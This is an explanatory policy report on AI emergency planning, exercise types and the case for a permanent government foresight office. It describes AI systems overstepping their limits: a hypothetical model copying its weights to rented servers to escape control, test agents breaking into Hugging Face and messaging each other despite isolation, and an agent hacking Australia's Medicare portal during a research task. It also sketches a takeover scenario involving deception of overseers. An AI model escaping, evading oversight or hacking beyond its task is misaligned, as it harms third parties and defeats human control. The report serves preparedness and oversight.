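# Government scenario planning for AI emergencies: a standing foresight office and repeated response exercises

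## Forecasts, scenarios, exercises and response plans: what each one is

Scenario planning for emergencies means describing crises that have not happened, working out what a government would have to do in each, and rehearsing the response. Governments have long planned this way for pandemics, wars and cyberattacks, and officials in the United States and Britain have begun to apply the method to dangerous developments in artificial intelligence (AI). The White House's 2025 AI Action Plan called for existing American incident response doctrine to include AI, and *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) begins its outline of the problem with that passage.

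*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examined three kinds of AI emergency for the US federal government: a powerful system escapes human control, a foreign actor steals a powerful model, or users get round a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. The first is usually called "loss of control", meaning that people can no longer adequately constrain what an AI system does. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) also includes the use of AI to concentrate power.

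### One case: a model copies itself to rented computers

In one hypothetical case, a frontier developer (a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models) is testing an unreleased model. The model copies itself from the company's systems onto servers that it rents from a cloud provider, and keeps running there. The copy is a file of model weights, the numbers produced by training. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model. Mengesha and colleagues mention this case in passing to show that just imagining it raises practical questions about who would notice, which agency would be responsible, and what legal powers could be used to stop it.

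A forecast states how likely an event is, or when it will happen. Here it might be "a 5 per cent chance before the end of 2028" (an invented figure). Forecasts help a government decide how much to spend and how soon, but an official with a perfect forecast of the escape would still not know whom to call. The odds are also disputed. Mengesha and colleagues note that experts' estimates of when advanced AI will arrive differ by orders of magnitude. Planners can also rank a danger correctly and still prepare for the wrong event. An influenza pandemic was at the top of Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the pandemic that came was caused by a different virus, and the preparations had not allowed for people who spread it without symptoms.

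Foresight is the organised study of several possible futures to improve present decisions, without predicting which one will happen. Alongside the escape, foresight staff would consider similar cases in which a foreign intelligence service steals the same weights, the company takes three months instead of three hours to find the copy, or the servers are in another country. A foresight office is a permanent government unit with the staff, budget and mandate to write such scenarios, run exercises on them and follow up on the findings.

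Each of those variants becomes a scenario when someone writes it out as a course of events for testing plans. Planners choose a scenario for what it reveals, not only for its likelihood. In one version of the escape, an engineer notices unexplained outbound traffic on Friday evening. By Saturday noon the company suspects that a copy of the weights is missing. On Sunday a cloud provider traces the copy to an account in a false name, and a second provider, abroad, reports something similar.

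Wasil and colleagues include a scenario if it is plausible, even if it is not certain. They vary the system's abilities, the developer's habits, the public mood and the government's awareness of the threat. In their loss-of-control scenario, a model speeds up its developer's research tenfold, and the safety team fears that it will soon hack its way out to a remote data centre. Some employees are alarmed but do not know whom in government to contact, a gap that an estimate of probability would not have revealed. One of the paper's recommendations is a hotline with staff who can recognise an AI emergency.

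A response plan sets out who acts, in what order, with what legal power and what resources. A playbook is a response plan for a single type of crisis, written as a sequence of decisions and actions. A playbook for the escape would name who takes the company's call, who may order the provider to cut off the servers, and who speaks to the public. It would also list signposts, which are observable events, agreed in advance, that trigger a review of plans or a prepared action.

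According to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*, the Super Intelligence Force leads on AI incidents in December 2026 ("super intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI). The task force has a 120-day term from mid-October. Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton chairs it, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, runs its committee on reporting and response. Below it, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) receives the cyber incident reports that the law requires, while specialist centres at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the National Security Agency (NSA) take voluntary reports of AI systems that act outside their instructions, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

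An exercise is a rehearsal in which people work through a scenario to find out whether they can do what the plan requires. For example, the plan may require a duty officer to call the cloud provider. The exercise may reveal that the officer has no weekend number for the provider, or that the provider's lawyers want a court order first.

### The seven exercise types

American agencies classify exercises using the Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP), which the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) publishes. It sets out principles and a common method for designing, running and evaluating exercises. FEMA's *Exercise Descriptions* divides seven types of exercise into two groups. Seminars, workshops, tabletops and games are discussion-based. Drills, functional exercises and full-scale exercises are operations-based, meaning that participants respond to the scenario with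 real actions, such as opening communications or mobilising staff. FEMA lists the uses of each type but not its limits; the limits below follow from what each type leaves out.

| Type | What participants do | What it can test in the running case | What it cannot test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seminar | Hear an overview of authorities, plans and procedures | Very little; at most, whether officials understand who holds which power | Any decision or action |
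| Workshop | Build a product together, such as a procedure or a mutual aid agreement | Whether agencies and cloud providers can agree on a shutdown procedure | Whether the procedure works |
| Tabletop | Discuss their response to a fictional emergency | Whether the plan has gaps, and whether people agree on who decides | Speed, equipment, staffing at night |
| Game | Make moves in teams, often in competition, and live with the consequences | How the choices of a company, a government and a rival state affect one another | Whether anyone could carry out those choices |
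| Drill | Practise one function in one organisation | Whether a provider's staff can find and isolate one customer's servers | Work between organisations |
| Functional | Run command and coordination in real time, while controllers usually simulate the movement of people and equipment | Whether duty officers reach each other and decide in time | Action on live systems |
| Full-scale | Respond in real time across many organisations, with real staff and resources | Most of the chain from alert to shutdown | How a real escaped model would behave |

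A tabletop exercise is a discussion in which people in assigned roles decide how to respond to a fictional crisis, without moving real resources. In the basic form, the scenario stays fixed and the group works through a list of problems. In the more advanced form, the facilitator introduces new pieces of information, called injects, and the players' decisions shape what happens next. The second cloud provider's report on Sunday would make a good inject because it arrives just when the players believe they have contained the model.

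Officials' agreement in a tabletop exercise is weak evidence that a plan will work in practice. They may agree that the provider should isolate the servers in under an hour, but only a drill at the provider will show whether that is realistic. FEMA notes that a series of drills can also prepare several organisations to work together in a full-scale exercise.

A functional exercise, in which nobody moves real equipment, loses a good deal of realism for floods and fires but less for AI emergencies, because much of the response to an escaped model consists of calls, orders and typed commands. The technical steps are harder to practise, since no provider will cut off paying customers for an exercise. Organisers could plant a harmless dummy model on rented servers and ask participants to find it, but this would not prepare them for a model that resists.

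For every type of exercise, HSEEP calls for an after-action report, which describes what the exercise showed and what should change. This is followed by what FEMA calls "improvement planning", in which organisations carry out the corrective actions. Ideally, each action has a named owner and a deadline.

### The parts of response capacity

A response capability is one thing a government can do to one target in a crisis, such as suspending a deployed model. Mengesha and colleagues write each capability as a verb and an object, following capability-based planning, a defence method that derives lists of capabilities from many scenarios at once. Response capacity is how well a government can detect, decide, coordinate and act in a real emergency. A government may have capabilities on paper but little capacity. Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* (June 2026) described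 new presidential directives that gave CISA central operational tasks. By then, CISA had lost about a third of its staff within a year and was on its third acting director.

Capacity has at least six parts, and an exercise can improve one of them and leave the other five where they were.

Detection comes first, and it currently depends heavily on the companies. In October 2026 Anthropic, a frontier developer, disclosed that a model in testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website in May and August, after a practice form failed to load. The company itself reported the episode to the government, according to Hoefer (2026) in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. Discovery and notice can both come late. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a security company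 executive with an interest in the issue, reports that 72 days passed before anyone noticed a false tip that a model had sent to the Philadelphia police, and 84 days passed between a breach in Australia and OpenAI's notice to that country. The first delay is a failure to detect the incident, while the second may include a failure to report it, which needs a different remedy.

Decision is the ability of someone with the authority to choose to do so on incomplete facts. In the running case, nobody may know at first whether the model left by itself or a thief took it, and the answer affects how the event is classified. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's limits or oversight. National Law Review's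 *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the agencies do not treat an event as a control incident if an outsider planted the instruction. Officials who wait to find out what happened before they act on the servers may act too late.

Mengesha and colleagues suggest that stopping the escaped model would require access to cloud providers and the legal power to compel a shutdown. It is uncertain how far American officials could compel either one quickly. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the task force's leaders warned companies they would not tolerate delayed notification, but that the White House account of their first meeting mentioned no discussion of new laws or rules. The October practices are voluntary. The task force's charter calls for ways to strengthen the federal response under existing authorities, according to Cybernews'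 *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. Horizon notes that in June 2026 the Commerce Department used existing export controls to restrict foreign access to a particular frontier model. It is hard to see how the same controls would reach a copy already running on a server in Virginia.

Coordination gets harder with every agency that has a legitimate claim to a role. The FBI investigates intrusions, CISA defends civilian federal networks, the NSA has much of the technical talent, and the State Department would probably have to make the call if the second copy is abroad. The task force itself has separate committees for reporting and response, critical infrastructure, and law enforcement, and the running case involves all three.

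Technical action means finding the copy, isolating it and shutting it down. The October practices call for developers to build mechanisms that can rapidly block or terminate an agent's activity, and to preserve the model weights and test environment for investigators, so responders need to know what not to delete. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that participants in a NIST workshop warned that AI agent failures may unfold faster than people can react. Where failures are that fast, engineers need to have prepared and authorised the action beforehand for it to be useful.

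The last part is public communication. Officials have to say something true and useful before they know much, and sometimes they have to calm people down. On 3 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the White House issued a statement repeating its assessment that recent discoveries by AI companies about cryptography posed no "immediate and widespread threat". If a government gives a similar assurance about an escaped model and then finds a second copy, people will be less likely to believe its next statement.

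CNAS (2025), a think tank in Washington, instead names three key capacities: situational awareness, policy agility and incident response. The six-part division is useful for judging exercises, because a tabletop exercise does not cover all six parts equally. The players don't have to detect the incident, because the facilitator announces it. They can practise decision, coordination and communication, and they can discover that a legal power is missing, but they don't isolate any servers.

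### Training, testing and research

People run exercises for three different purposes, which call for different designs.

Training exercises are meant to teach the participants. A facilitator who wants officials to understand the escape scenario will stop to explain what model weights are, correct mistakes on the spot and perhaps let the group succeed. Organizers can judge the training by what participants know or do afterwards. FEMA also counts "changes in perceptions" among the aims of a tabletop. Making a legislator more worried about cloud providers would meet that aim, but it wouldn't make the plan any better or worse.

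A test is meant to find flaws in the plan. The facilitator must not help players who get stuck, the players should be the people who would hold those posts in a real emergency, and the evaluators need to write down beforehand what counts as failure. If the duty officer cannot reach the provider, the test has been useful because it exposed a flaw, even if the participants found it uncomfortable.

Research on decisions requires running the same scenario with many groups and changing one detail between them. For example, half the groups might learn at the start that the model escaped on its own, while the other half learn only that the weights are gone. If the first half consistently orders a shutdown sooner across enough sessions, the researcher has learned something about how people decide. A single session with twelve officials provides only anecdotal evidence, though it may be useful.

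Real exercises mix these purposes, probably partly because senior people have little time and organisers want to get as much as possible from each session. CISA ran two tabletop exercises on AI security incidents with companies, federal agencies and international participants. *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* lists objectives that include exploring opportunities for information sharing, examining companies' response procedures and identifying where plans need improvement. The second exercise also tested a draft playbook. Exploration and testing conflict, because players who are free to invent a better procedure no longer show whether the written one works. Combining them does no harm as long as nobody treats the players' satisfaction as evidence that the playbook is sound.

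## The argument for a standing office, premise by premise

The argument for a permanent AI foresight office has five premises: (1) AI emergencies can arrive with little warning; (2) responding to them takes legal powers and contacts that nobody can improvise; (3) no existing body prepares for them adequately; (4) planning and rehearsal improve the response; and (5) a permanent unit does this work better than a commission, a think tank or the AI companies themselves. The conclusion depends on all five. Someone who rejects only the fifth, for example, still has reason to plan and rehearse, but could leave the work to CISA or a temporary task force.

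### The 2024 proposal

Wasil and colleagues proposed such an office for the US federal government in 2024. For each threat, they wrote a plausible scenario, listed ways officials could detect and respond to it, then looked for gaps.

In their loss-of-control scenario, competition pushes a developer to hand much of its research to a new model. Tests suggest the model is close to being able to deceive the scientists who oversee it. The safety team asks for a pause, but the leadership refuses because a less careful rival might get there first. By the end, earlier versions of the model have designed most of the security measures, which the staff cannot check. The authors concede that this particular takeover story is unlikely on its own. They want the government to use the first 48 hours after the warning signs appear to halt development, secure the model's weights and bring AI and security experts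 together.

In the theft scenario, the developer has already decided to stop and work on safeguards when a foreign state steals the weights, probably with an insider's help. In the biological scenario, a company publishes the weights of a model that has passed its safety tests, and within a few months someone finds a cheap way round the safeguards. In both scenarios, most of the proposed effort goes into prevention, since nobody can recall weights once they are out. Most of the useful work in two of the three scenarios therefore has to happen before the emergency starts, which is a problem for the view of the office as mainly a crisis team.

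They found gaps in detection, escalation and response. Company staff would see the danger first, but the reporting rules of the time covered the results of formal safety tests, so a company could stay silent about an alarming ability that a researcher noticed another way. A junior official who received a warning might not know whom to tell, and a senior one might not see why a model that is good at AI research is a security problem. Few officials had thought about how to respond, and the National Preparedness Report, FEMA's review of the country's readiness for disasters, did not include AI risks.

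The paper made ten recommendations. Three were for detection: regular government interviews with developers' staff, the expert hotline, and auditors inside the companies, like the resident inspectors at American nuclear plants. Six others called for better-informed officials, a clearer division of work between agencies, written plans with triggers, regular drills, stronger protection of model weights, and channels for warning other countries. The tenth was the standing office, which would forecast dangerous capabilities, stay in touch with the companies, write the plans, and alert the president in an emergency. It was modeled on the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy, which Congress created after COVID-19.

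Parts of this are now out of date. President Trump revoked the Biden administration's executive order on AI in January 2025, and the paper had treated its reporting rules as a useful first step. But NIST and NSA now take voluntary incident reports, the Super Intelligence Force leads on AI incidents, and CISA has held two tabletop exercises. A legal requirement for auditors inside companies is still only a proposal. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research asked senators on 30 September 2026 to consider requiring developers to give independent researchers the same access as employees, according to LaCasse in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*. The assumption that AI would accelerate AI research has also become less speculative. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said at the same hearing that AI now writes almost all the code the leading companies rely on.

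### How much warning there would be

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), the attack ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated independently and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from each other, but they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

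The attack supports the premise well, because it was over before the public heard of it, and the developer needed another week to recognise its own part in it. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told the Senate hearing that the attack was a concrete example of what many people had long anticipated, LaCasse reports. Governments have had plenty of warning about what kind of event to expect, but almost none about when it would happen. The argument for an office depends only on the lack of warning about timing, because arrangements made beforehand save time once an event occurs.

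Claims about a much larger disaster have weaker support. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reports that many industry insiders expect a major event within six to twelve months. The executives it describes think this will most likely be a cyberattack that cuts off banking, internet access or even power and water. Most of the article's sources are unnamed, so readers can't check their past predictions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in September that a swarm of agents could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Greg Notch, the technology chief of the security company Expel, called that idea "far-fetched", according to Entrepreneur's *AI Leaders Are Privately Gaming Out What Happens*. If Notch is right, a small office would still be worth having, but a large one would be harder to justify.

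Between 16 and 20 July, a prepared government could have called the few companies able to run as many agents as the Hugging Face attack involved and asked each to check its logs. That might have saved a few days, but it would not have stopped the attack, which had already ended. Preventing it would have required inspecting OpenAI's test environment in advance, which takes a legal right or the company's consent. A foresight office could have pointed out that no such right existed, but could not have created one.

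Some critics object to this planning because speculative scenarios take attention from the many harms that are already happening. Think Digital Partners' *UK urged to develop AI crisis response strategy to counter disinformation* (2026) reports that researchers found at least 15 major international crises since July 2024 in which AI-enabled information threats, such as deepfakes and bot networks, played a part. These include the Southport murders in 2024 and the Bondi beach attack in 2025. In some cases, misleading content made police work harder. Curi also describes a hacker who allegedly used Chinese models to steal the data of tens of thousands of South Korean bank customers.

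The objection is strong against an office that studies only escaped models. But deepfakes after a terrorist attack are also an emergency, with hours to respond, and a foresight office could make them one of its first scenarios. It could also check its plans against real cases. The objection still holds for harms that build up slowly, such as biased hiring software. An emergency office does nothing about those harms, and it competes with work on them for the small group of officials who understand AI.

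### Powers and contacts that nobody can improvise

The historical support for this premise comes mainly from Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the London policy institute Chatham House. They studied the responses to the 2007–08 financial crisis, the 2017 WannaCry ransomware attack and COVID-19, and concluded that governance after a crisis works best when it can use existing institutions, expertise and monitoring. In the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve and the US Treasury had extraordinary powers to use, and central banks and finance ministries coordinated emergency lending and bank guarantees. Wilkinson and colleagues argue that crises speed up the use of such channels but rarely create them.

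WannaCry hit a looser network, infecting more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. Private companies led the first response. Some British hospital trusts shut down their own systems as a precaution because central advice had not reached them early enough. Governments strengthened their national cyber authorities afterwards.

The best objection, which comes from the same history, is that governments evidently can improvise a good deal if they have weeks. Congress passed the bank rescue programme in the middle of the 2008 crisis. The G20 became the main forum for economic coordination during that crisis, and governments built the Financial Stability Board, which monitors risks to the world's financial system, from a weaker predecessor. A Democratic aide whom Curi cites pointed to 2008 and COVID-19 as times when Washington did cooperate. Wilkinson and colleagues chose three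 contrasting cases rather than attempting a full survey, and they mostly ask how lasting international rules emerge after a crisis. Their evidence is less informative about the first weekend, when an official needs a cloud provider to cut off a server and no legislature can act in time. For powers of that kind, the premise is convincing mainly because the timescale is so short.

Their recommendations would shorten the delay. They want governments to give AI safety institutes formal crisis mandates and agree in advance on the conditions that trigger emergency decision powers, subject to democratic accountability. Chatham House adds that the Financial Stability Board could extend its existing crisis arrangements to financial shocks caused by AI without waiting for a new treaty.

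The Australian Medicare case is a test of the contacts. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs it from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament. On 18 June (19 June in Australia), an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then hacked into the Medicare statistics portal and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

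OpenAI's security team had documented the intrusion by 12 August. At 2.42am on 10 September the company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address for tips from the public. The agency's cybersecurity team saw the message almost 36 hours later, during its daily check of the inbox. After a weekend and some testing, the team confirmed the weakness on 15 September, told the Australian Signals Directorate and took the portal offline. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator heard about it on 19 September.

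| Period | Length | Who knew | What might have shortened it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 June to 12 August | About eight weeks | Nobody, as far as the documents show | Closer monitoring of agents by OpenAI |
| 12 August to 10 September | 29 days | OpenAI | A legal duty to give early notice |
| 10 to 19 September | Nine days | Services Australia, then the signals directorate and one minister's office | A staffed contact point for AI incidents, and a rule on whom to tell |

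A prepared government could have saved most of the nine days with a duty officer and a phone number, and some of the 29 days by passing a law. It could have done almost nothing to shorten the first eight weeks, the longest delay, because the evidence was in OpenAI's records. The company found it only in a review of what Information Age describes as "billions of agent evaluation and training runs".

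Contacts alone would not have been enough either, and a legal duty to report breaches would have helped more. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), citing the Guardian, reports that acting prime minister Richard Marles met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier in September, but Altman did not mention the breach. OpenAI said it had wanted to finish its investigation and then give a detailed account. Its strategy chief, Jason Kwon, apologised at an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October and said it was "better to inform, even with partial information". According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), he also said the company would support mandatory reporting of breaches.

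### Whether existing bodies already do the work

Australia had the bodies an advocate of preparedness might ask for: a signals directorate, a cyber coordinator and, since early 2026, an AI Safety Institute. Yet on the ninth day, when one of the minister's staff asked whether Services Australia had contacted the institute, the agency's security chief, Garrett McDonald, replied that it had not. His team had been concentrating on verifying and fixing the problem, Information Age reports.

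That was a reasonable priority for a cybersecurity team. Its rating of the incident as "low" in impact was also reasonable, if the measure is how much sensitive data was lost. But the rating didn't reflect how strange it was that an agent given a research task had broken into a government server. Wasil and colleagues had described almost this problem in 2024, where officials receive the information but don't recognise why it should go further up.

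The case therefore supports the premise that preparation was inadequate, but it weakens the inference that a new office is the solution. Services Australia could just as easily have left another office out of the emails. It would have cost almost nothing to add a line to the agency's incident procedure requiring staff to call the AI Safety Institute whenever a developer reports an intrusion by its own model.

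American critics can also object that much of what a new office might do in a cyber emergency would overlap with the work of CISA, the FBI, NIST, NSA or the Super Intelligence Force. But their preparation is weak in places, since the Super Intelligence Force is temporary and CISA is short of staff. Wasil and colleagues also cite a 2023 FEMA report that found significant gaps in planning, training, exercises and coordination for emergencies in general. Critics can use that finding too, because if the country is poorly prepared for disasters of every kind, some of the money for an AI office might do more good at FEMA.

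Government review of new models would not fill the gap by itself. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that in May 2026 the White House was weighing an executive order that would give it a formal role in vetting models before they reach the market. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* includes a report that the process might resemble one under development in Britain. By the end of September, several leading developers had signed a testing commitment at the White House, but it was voluntary. The agent that entered the Medicare portal was also internal, so a check before public release could easily have come too late.

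Congress has also been looking at liability. LaCasse reports that Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy plan a bill with civil and criminal penalties for developers whose agents hack others. The threat of penalties might make companies more careful, but duty officers would still need instructions for responding to an emergency, including on a weekend.

No one on the American list has the permanent job of writing scenarios that cross agency boundaries and checking, a year later, whether the agencies fixed what went wrong. An office limited to that job would duplicate fairly little existing work, but it would duplicate a lot if it also took reports, investigated incidents and directed the response.

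### What rehearsal could add

Wasil and colleagues expect regular drills to train staff, expose weak points and confirm that escalation and response procedures work. The Medicare case makes this plausible. If Services Australia had run an exercise that began with a developer's email to the public inbox before dawn on a Thursday, the players would probably have discovered within an afternoon that nobody would read the email until the next day, and that nobody was responsible for calling the AI Safety Institute.

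That account is plausible, but it relies on hindsight and can't replace measuring whether organisations that run exercises respond better. Planners may also base exercises on the last incident and fail to prepare for a different one.

A more basic objection is that exercises cannot supply a technical remedy that does not exist. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that companies are building emergency brakes for AI systems, but that researchers don't yet know whether people can stop a system designed to evade them. An exercise can help the government get the right engineer on the phone within ten minutes. If the engineer cannot stop the system, the government still doesn't control it, but has gained some time to warn people and disconnect what it can, which may be valuable.

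### Why a permanent unit, and why not the companies

A commission can write a good report, but after it disbands, nobody is left to check whether agencies have made the changes it recommended. Think tanks last longer and can write good scenarios, as Wasil and his co-authors did from outside government. But think tanks normally lack access to classified intelligence and cannot make an agency act on a finding. A standing office could have that access and the time to follow up.

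The companies have a better claim, because they know the most. Wilkinson and colleagues note that private companies control most of the data on what AI systems can do and how they fail. Curi reported on 9 October 2026 that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were already working privately through scenarios for a public and political revolt after a catastrophe. The planners assumed that Democrats would be in a stronger position after the November midterms and would move fast to shut AI down. They also expected obstacles to a shutdown: a Congress that lacked the expertise, an economy that depends on AI construction, and models that anyone can already download.

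According to Curi, the planning includes testing worst-case scenarios but is mainly about educating members of Congress. The executives know that regulation cannot pass now, and they want to shape the laws politicians will turn to after a disaster. OpenAI told her that its teams work through a range of scenarios but that it does not treat them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. Her account concerns the political aftermath, and the companies may well have technical response plans too.

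Even if companies planned well, no one would be responsible for the public decisions. A developer cannot order a cloud provider to cut off another customer or decide what a government tells its citizens. It also has its own interests to protect. In the Medicare case, OpenAI wanted a complete account before it told anyone. That was understandable for a company worried about getting the facts wrong, but it left the portal's operator unaware of the weakness for another 29 days. Government planners need companies to take part in the planning, but must also be able to overrule them.

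The best objection to a permanent unit is that formal permanence guarantees very little. A later president can ignore the office, Congress can cut its budget, and governments have closed such units before. A temporary task force with the president's attention might get more done in 120 days than a neglected office would in ten years. But the task force would be less able to repeat an exercise after the staff have changed, which happens every few years in most agencies.

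## What happened to earlier government foresight units

Several governments have tried to establish permanent foresight units, though not for AI. Most of the attempts in the United States failed. Congress closed one unit in 1995, and the executive branch abolished or emptied three more in 2025.

Four tests help to separate an institution from one official's project. The first is a legal basis, ideally a statute that creates the unit by name, because only the legislature can repeal a statute, while a new minister can cancel a predecessor's memo. The second is a budget that the parent organisation cannot quietly spend on something else. The third is a regular product with a known recipient, so that somebody notices when it fails to appear. The fourth is a decision-maker who must respond to the findings, even if only to reject them. These tests measure how firmly a government has established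 a unit, so a unit could pass all four and still write poor scenarios.

### Congress's technology office and its partial replacement

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 because members felt unable to check what the executive branch told them about technology. Representative Chuck Mosher complained that Congress was "constantly outmanned and outgunned by the expertise of the executive agencies". The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* describes a structure designed to keep either party from taking control of the office. Six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties, sat on the board that set its policies and appointed its director. Most studies began with a request from a committee chair. The director could also start one, but only after consulting the board.

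OTA had its own budget, which grew from $2 million in fiscal year 1974 to $21.3 million in 1995, and Congress capped its staff at 143 for its last decade. It produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other documents, which set out options without recommending a policy. It therefore passed the first two tests easily and the third fairly well, although its reports came on request rather than on a fixed date. It failed the fourth because nobody had to respond to an OTA report, not even the committee that had requested it. The Scientist judged in 1995 that an OTA report only occasionally had a clear, identifiable impact. That is a demanding standard, because there is little evidence of a report's effect when it keeps a bad idea out of a bill.

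In 1995 a Congress intent on shrinking government withdrew funding from the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which closed on 29 September (Office of Technology Assessment, 1996). Critics had said that its reports were too slow for legislators, that some were biased, and above all that it duplicated other agencies' work. Senator Jim Sasser, who chaired the subcommittee in charge of OTA's funding, had already said in 1979 that colleagues kept complaining to him about duplication.

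Other agencies did not fill the gap after OTA closed, even if some of its work had duplicated theirs, as critics charged. The obvious candidate to take over was the General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office), which audits the executive branch for Congress. Its head, Charles Bowsher, told the Los Angeles Times (1995) that GAO could do some of the work but lacked the expertise for most of the high-technology reports. GAO was also shrinking, from at least 5,300 staff to 3,500. From 2002 to 2019 it published 16 technology assessments, fewer than one a year. OTA had produced more than 30 documents a year, though many were much less substantial than a full assessment.

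GAO set up a small Center for Strategic Foresight in 2018. In 2019, at the direction of Congress, it formed a Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team, with plans to grow from 49 analysts to 140. In 2022, the Foundation for American Innovation's *Congress Needs Foresight on Future AI Risks* proposed that the team study catastrophic AI risks. Both units rely on GAO's legal basis and budget, so a future head of GAO could merge or shrink them. They come closer than OTA did to passing the fourth test, because a federal agency must tell Congress in writing what it has done about a GAO recommendation. But this duty seldom applies to foresight, because GAO's technology assessments usually offer options rather than recommendations.

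### Two small offices in the national security agencies

The Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment had a much weaker legal basis. According to CNAS (2025), it began in 1973 with an agreement between Secretary of State Henry Kissinger and Secretary of Defense James Schlesinger. Its job was to give the defense secretary an independent comparison of American and Soviet military strength, including trends and likely problems. Its founder, Andrew Marshall, ran it until 2015, the Honolulu Star-Advertiser (2025) reports. The small office also paid for outside research, such as a 2003 study of Soviet and Russian influence on Chinese military doctrine by the Dupuy Institute, a military history group.

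The Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment wrote mainly for one reader, the defense secretary, who was free to ignore it. On 13 March 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo ordering the Pentagon to reassign all the office's employees and cancel its contracts, according to Breaking Defense's *Hegseth ‘disestablishing’ Office of Net Assessment, Pentagon’s strategic analysis specialists* (2025). Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, said the department would rebuild the office to fit its strategic priorities (Bertuca, *Hegseth to restructure Office of Net Assessment*, 2025). He did not explain how the new mission would differ from the old one. Hegseth gave officials 30 days to plan a replacement, according to The Dupuy Institute's *The Closing of OSD Net Assessment* (2025). CNAS concluded that the office would no longer be an autonomous centre of strategic thinking. Even if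 the Pentagon carries out the plan in full, the new staff may be more careful about bringing the secretary bad news, because they will know that a secretary dissolved the last office with one memo.

The National Intelligence Council, which produces analysis for all the American intelligence agencies, had a long-range unit called the Strategic Futures Group. Its main product was *Global Trends*, a public report on the next 15 to 20 years. Starting in 1997, a new edition came out every four or five years. *How Tulsi Gabbard Is Censoring the Future*, an opinion piece reposted on QOSHE, credits earlier editions with pointing to the possibility of global pandemics and increased migration.

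Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, eliminated the group in August 2025. Her office's *Fact Sheet* accuses the group of neglecting its purpose and officials of using it to push a partisan agenda. Her team had reviewed the draft 2025 edition and concluded that it broke professional analytic standards to spread a political agenda that "ran counter to all of the current President's national security priorities".

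The fact sheet combines two complaints, that the draft's analysis was bad and that it conflicted with the president's priorities. Bad analysis is a good reason to correct a report or replace its writers. Conflict with a president's priorities is not evidence of bad analysis, and a long-range report that never conflicted with them would be of little use. The fact sheet gives no examples of the faults in the draft. Former officials told the New York Times that the draft's material on climate change had become an obstacle to the administration's support for fossil fuels, according to Straight Arrow News' *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent*. Outsiders would need the draft itself to judge who is right. Saving money was probably not the main motive, because the fact sheet lists savings of between $7 million and $40 million a year from each of four other changes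 but gives no figure for closing the group.

Gabbard kept the parent council, moved it to her headquarters and gave it work from three centres she was cutting back. In March 2026 it led preparation of the annual threat assessment, the intelligence agencies' public report to Congress on dangers to the country (ODNI 2026, introduction).

### The pandemic office: a statute without staff

The Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy was the model for the AI office that Wasil and colleagues proposed in 2024, so its fate is the most relevant to their proposal. Congress created it inside the Executive Office of the President in December 2022, after agencies had struggled to coordinate their response to COVID-19. *Congress Builds a Safety Net (Part 2)*, from Malone News, a partisan newsletter that makes a conservative case for the office, lists the statute's main requirements: a director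 appointed by the president, a report to Congress every two years, and a five-year outlook on preparedness.

The office peaked at 15 employees in 2024, according to NOTUS's *The White House Is Back in the Pandemic Preparedness Game. Barely*. Much of its work went into a playbook for responding to outbreaks. The Biden administration's staff all left after the change of president in January 2025, and by mid-2025 the office was empty. The new administration chose Gerald Parker, a biosecurity expert, to lead it, but he had resigned by the end of July, as STAT (2025) reported. Accounts differ on whether he ever formally held the post, because Think Global Health describes the office as having had no director after the inauguration.

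Staff left and the White House did not replace them. Congress had not repealed the law, and the president had not ordered the office closed.

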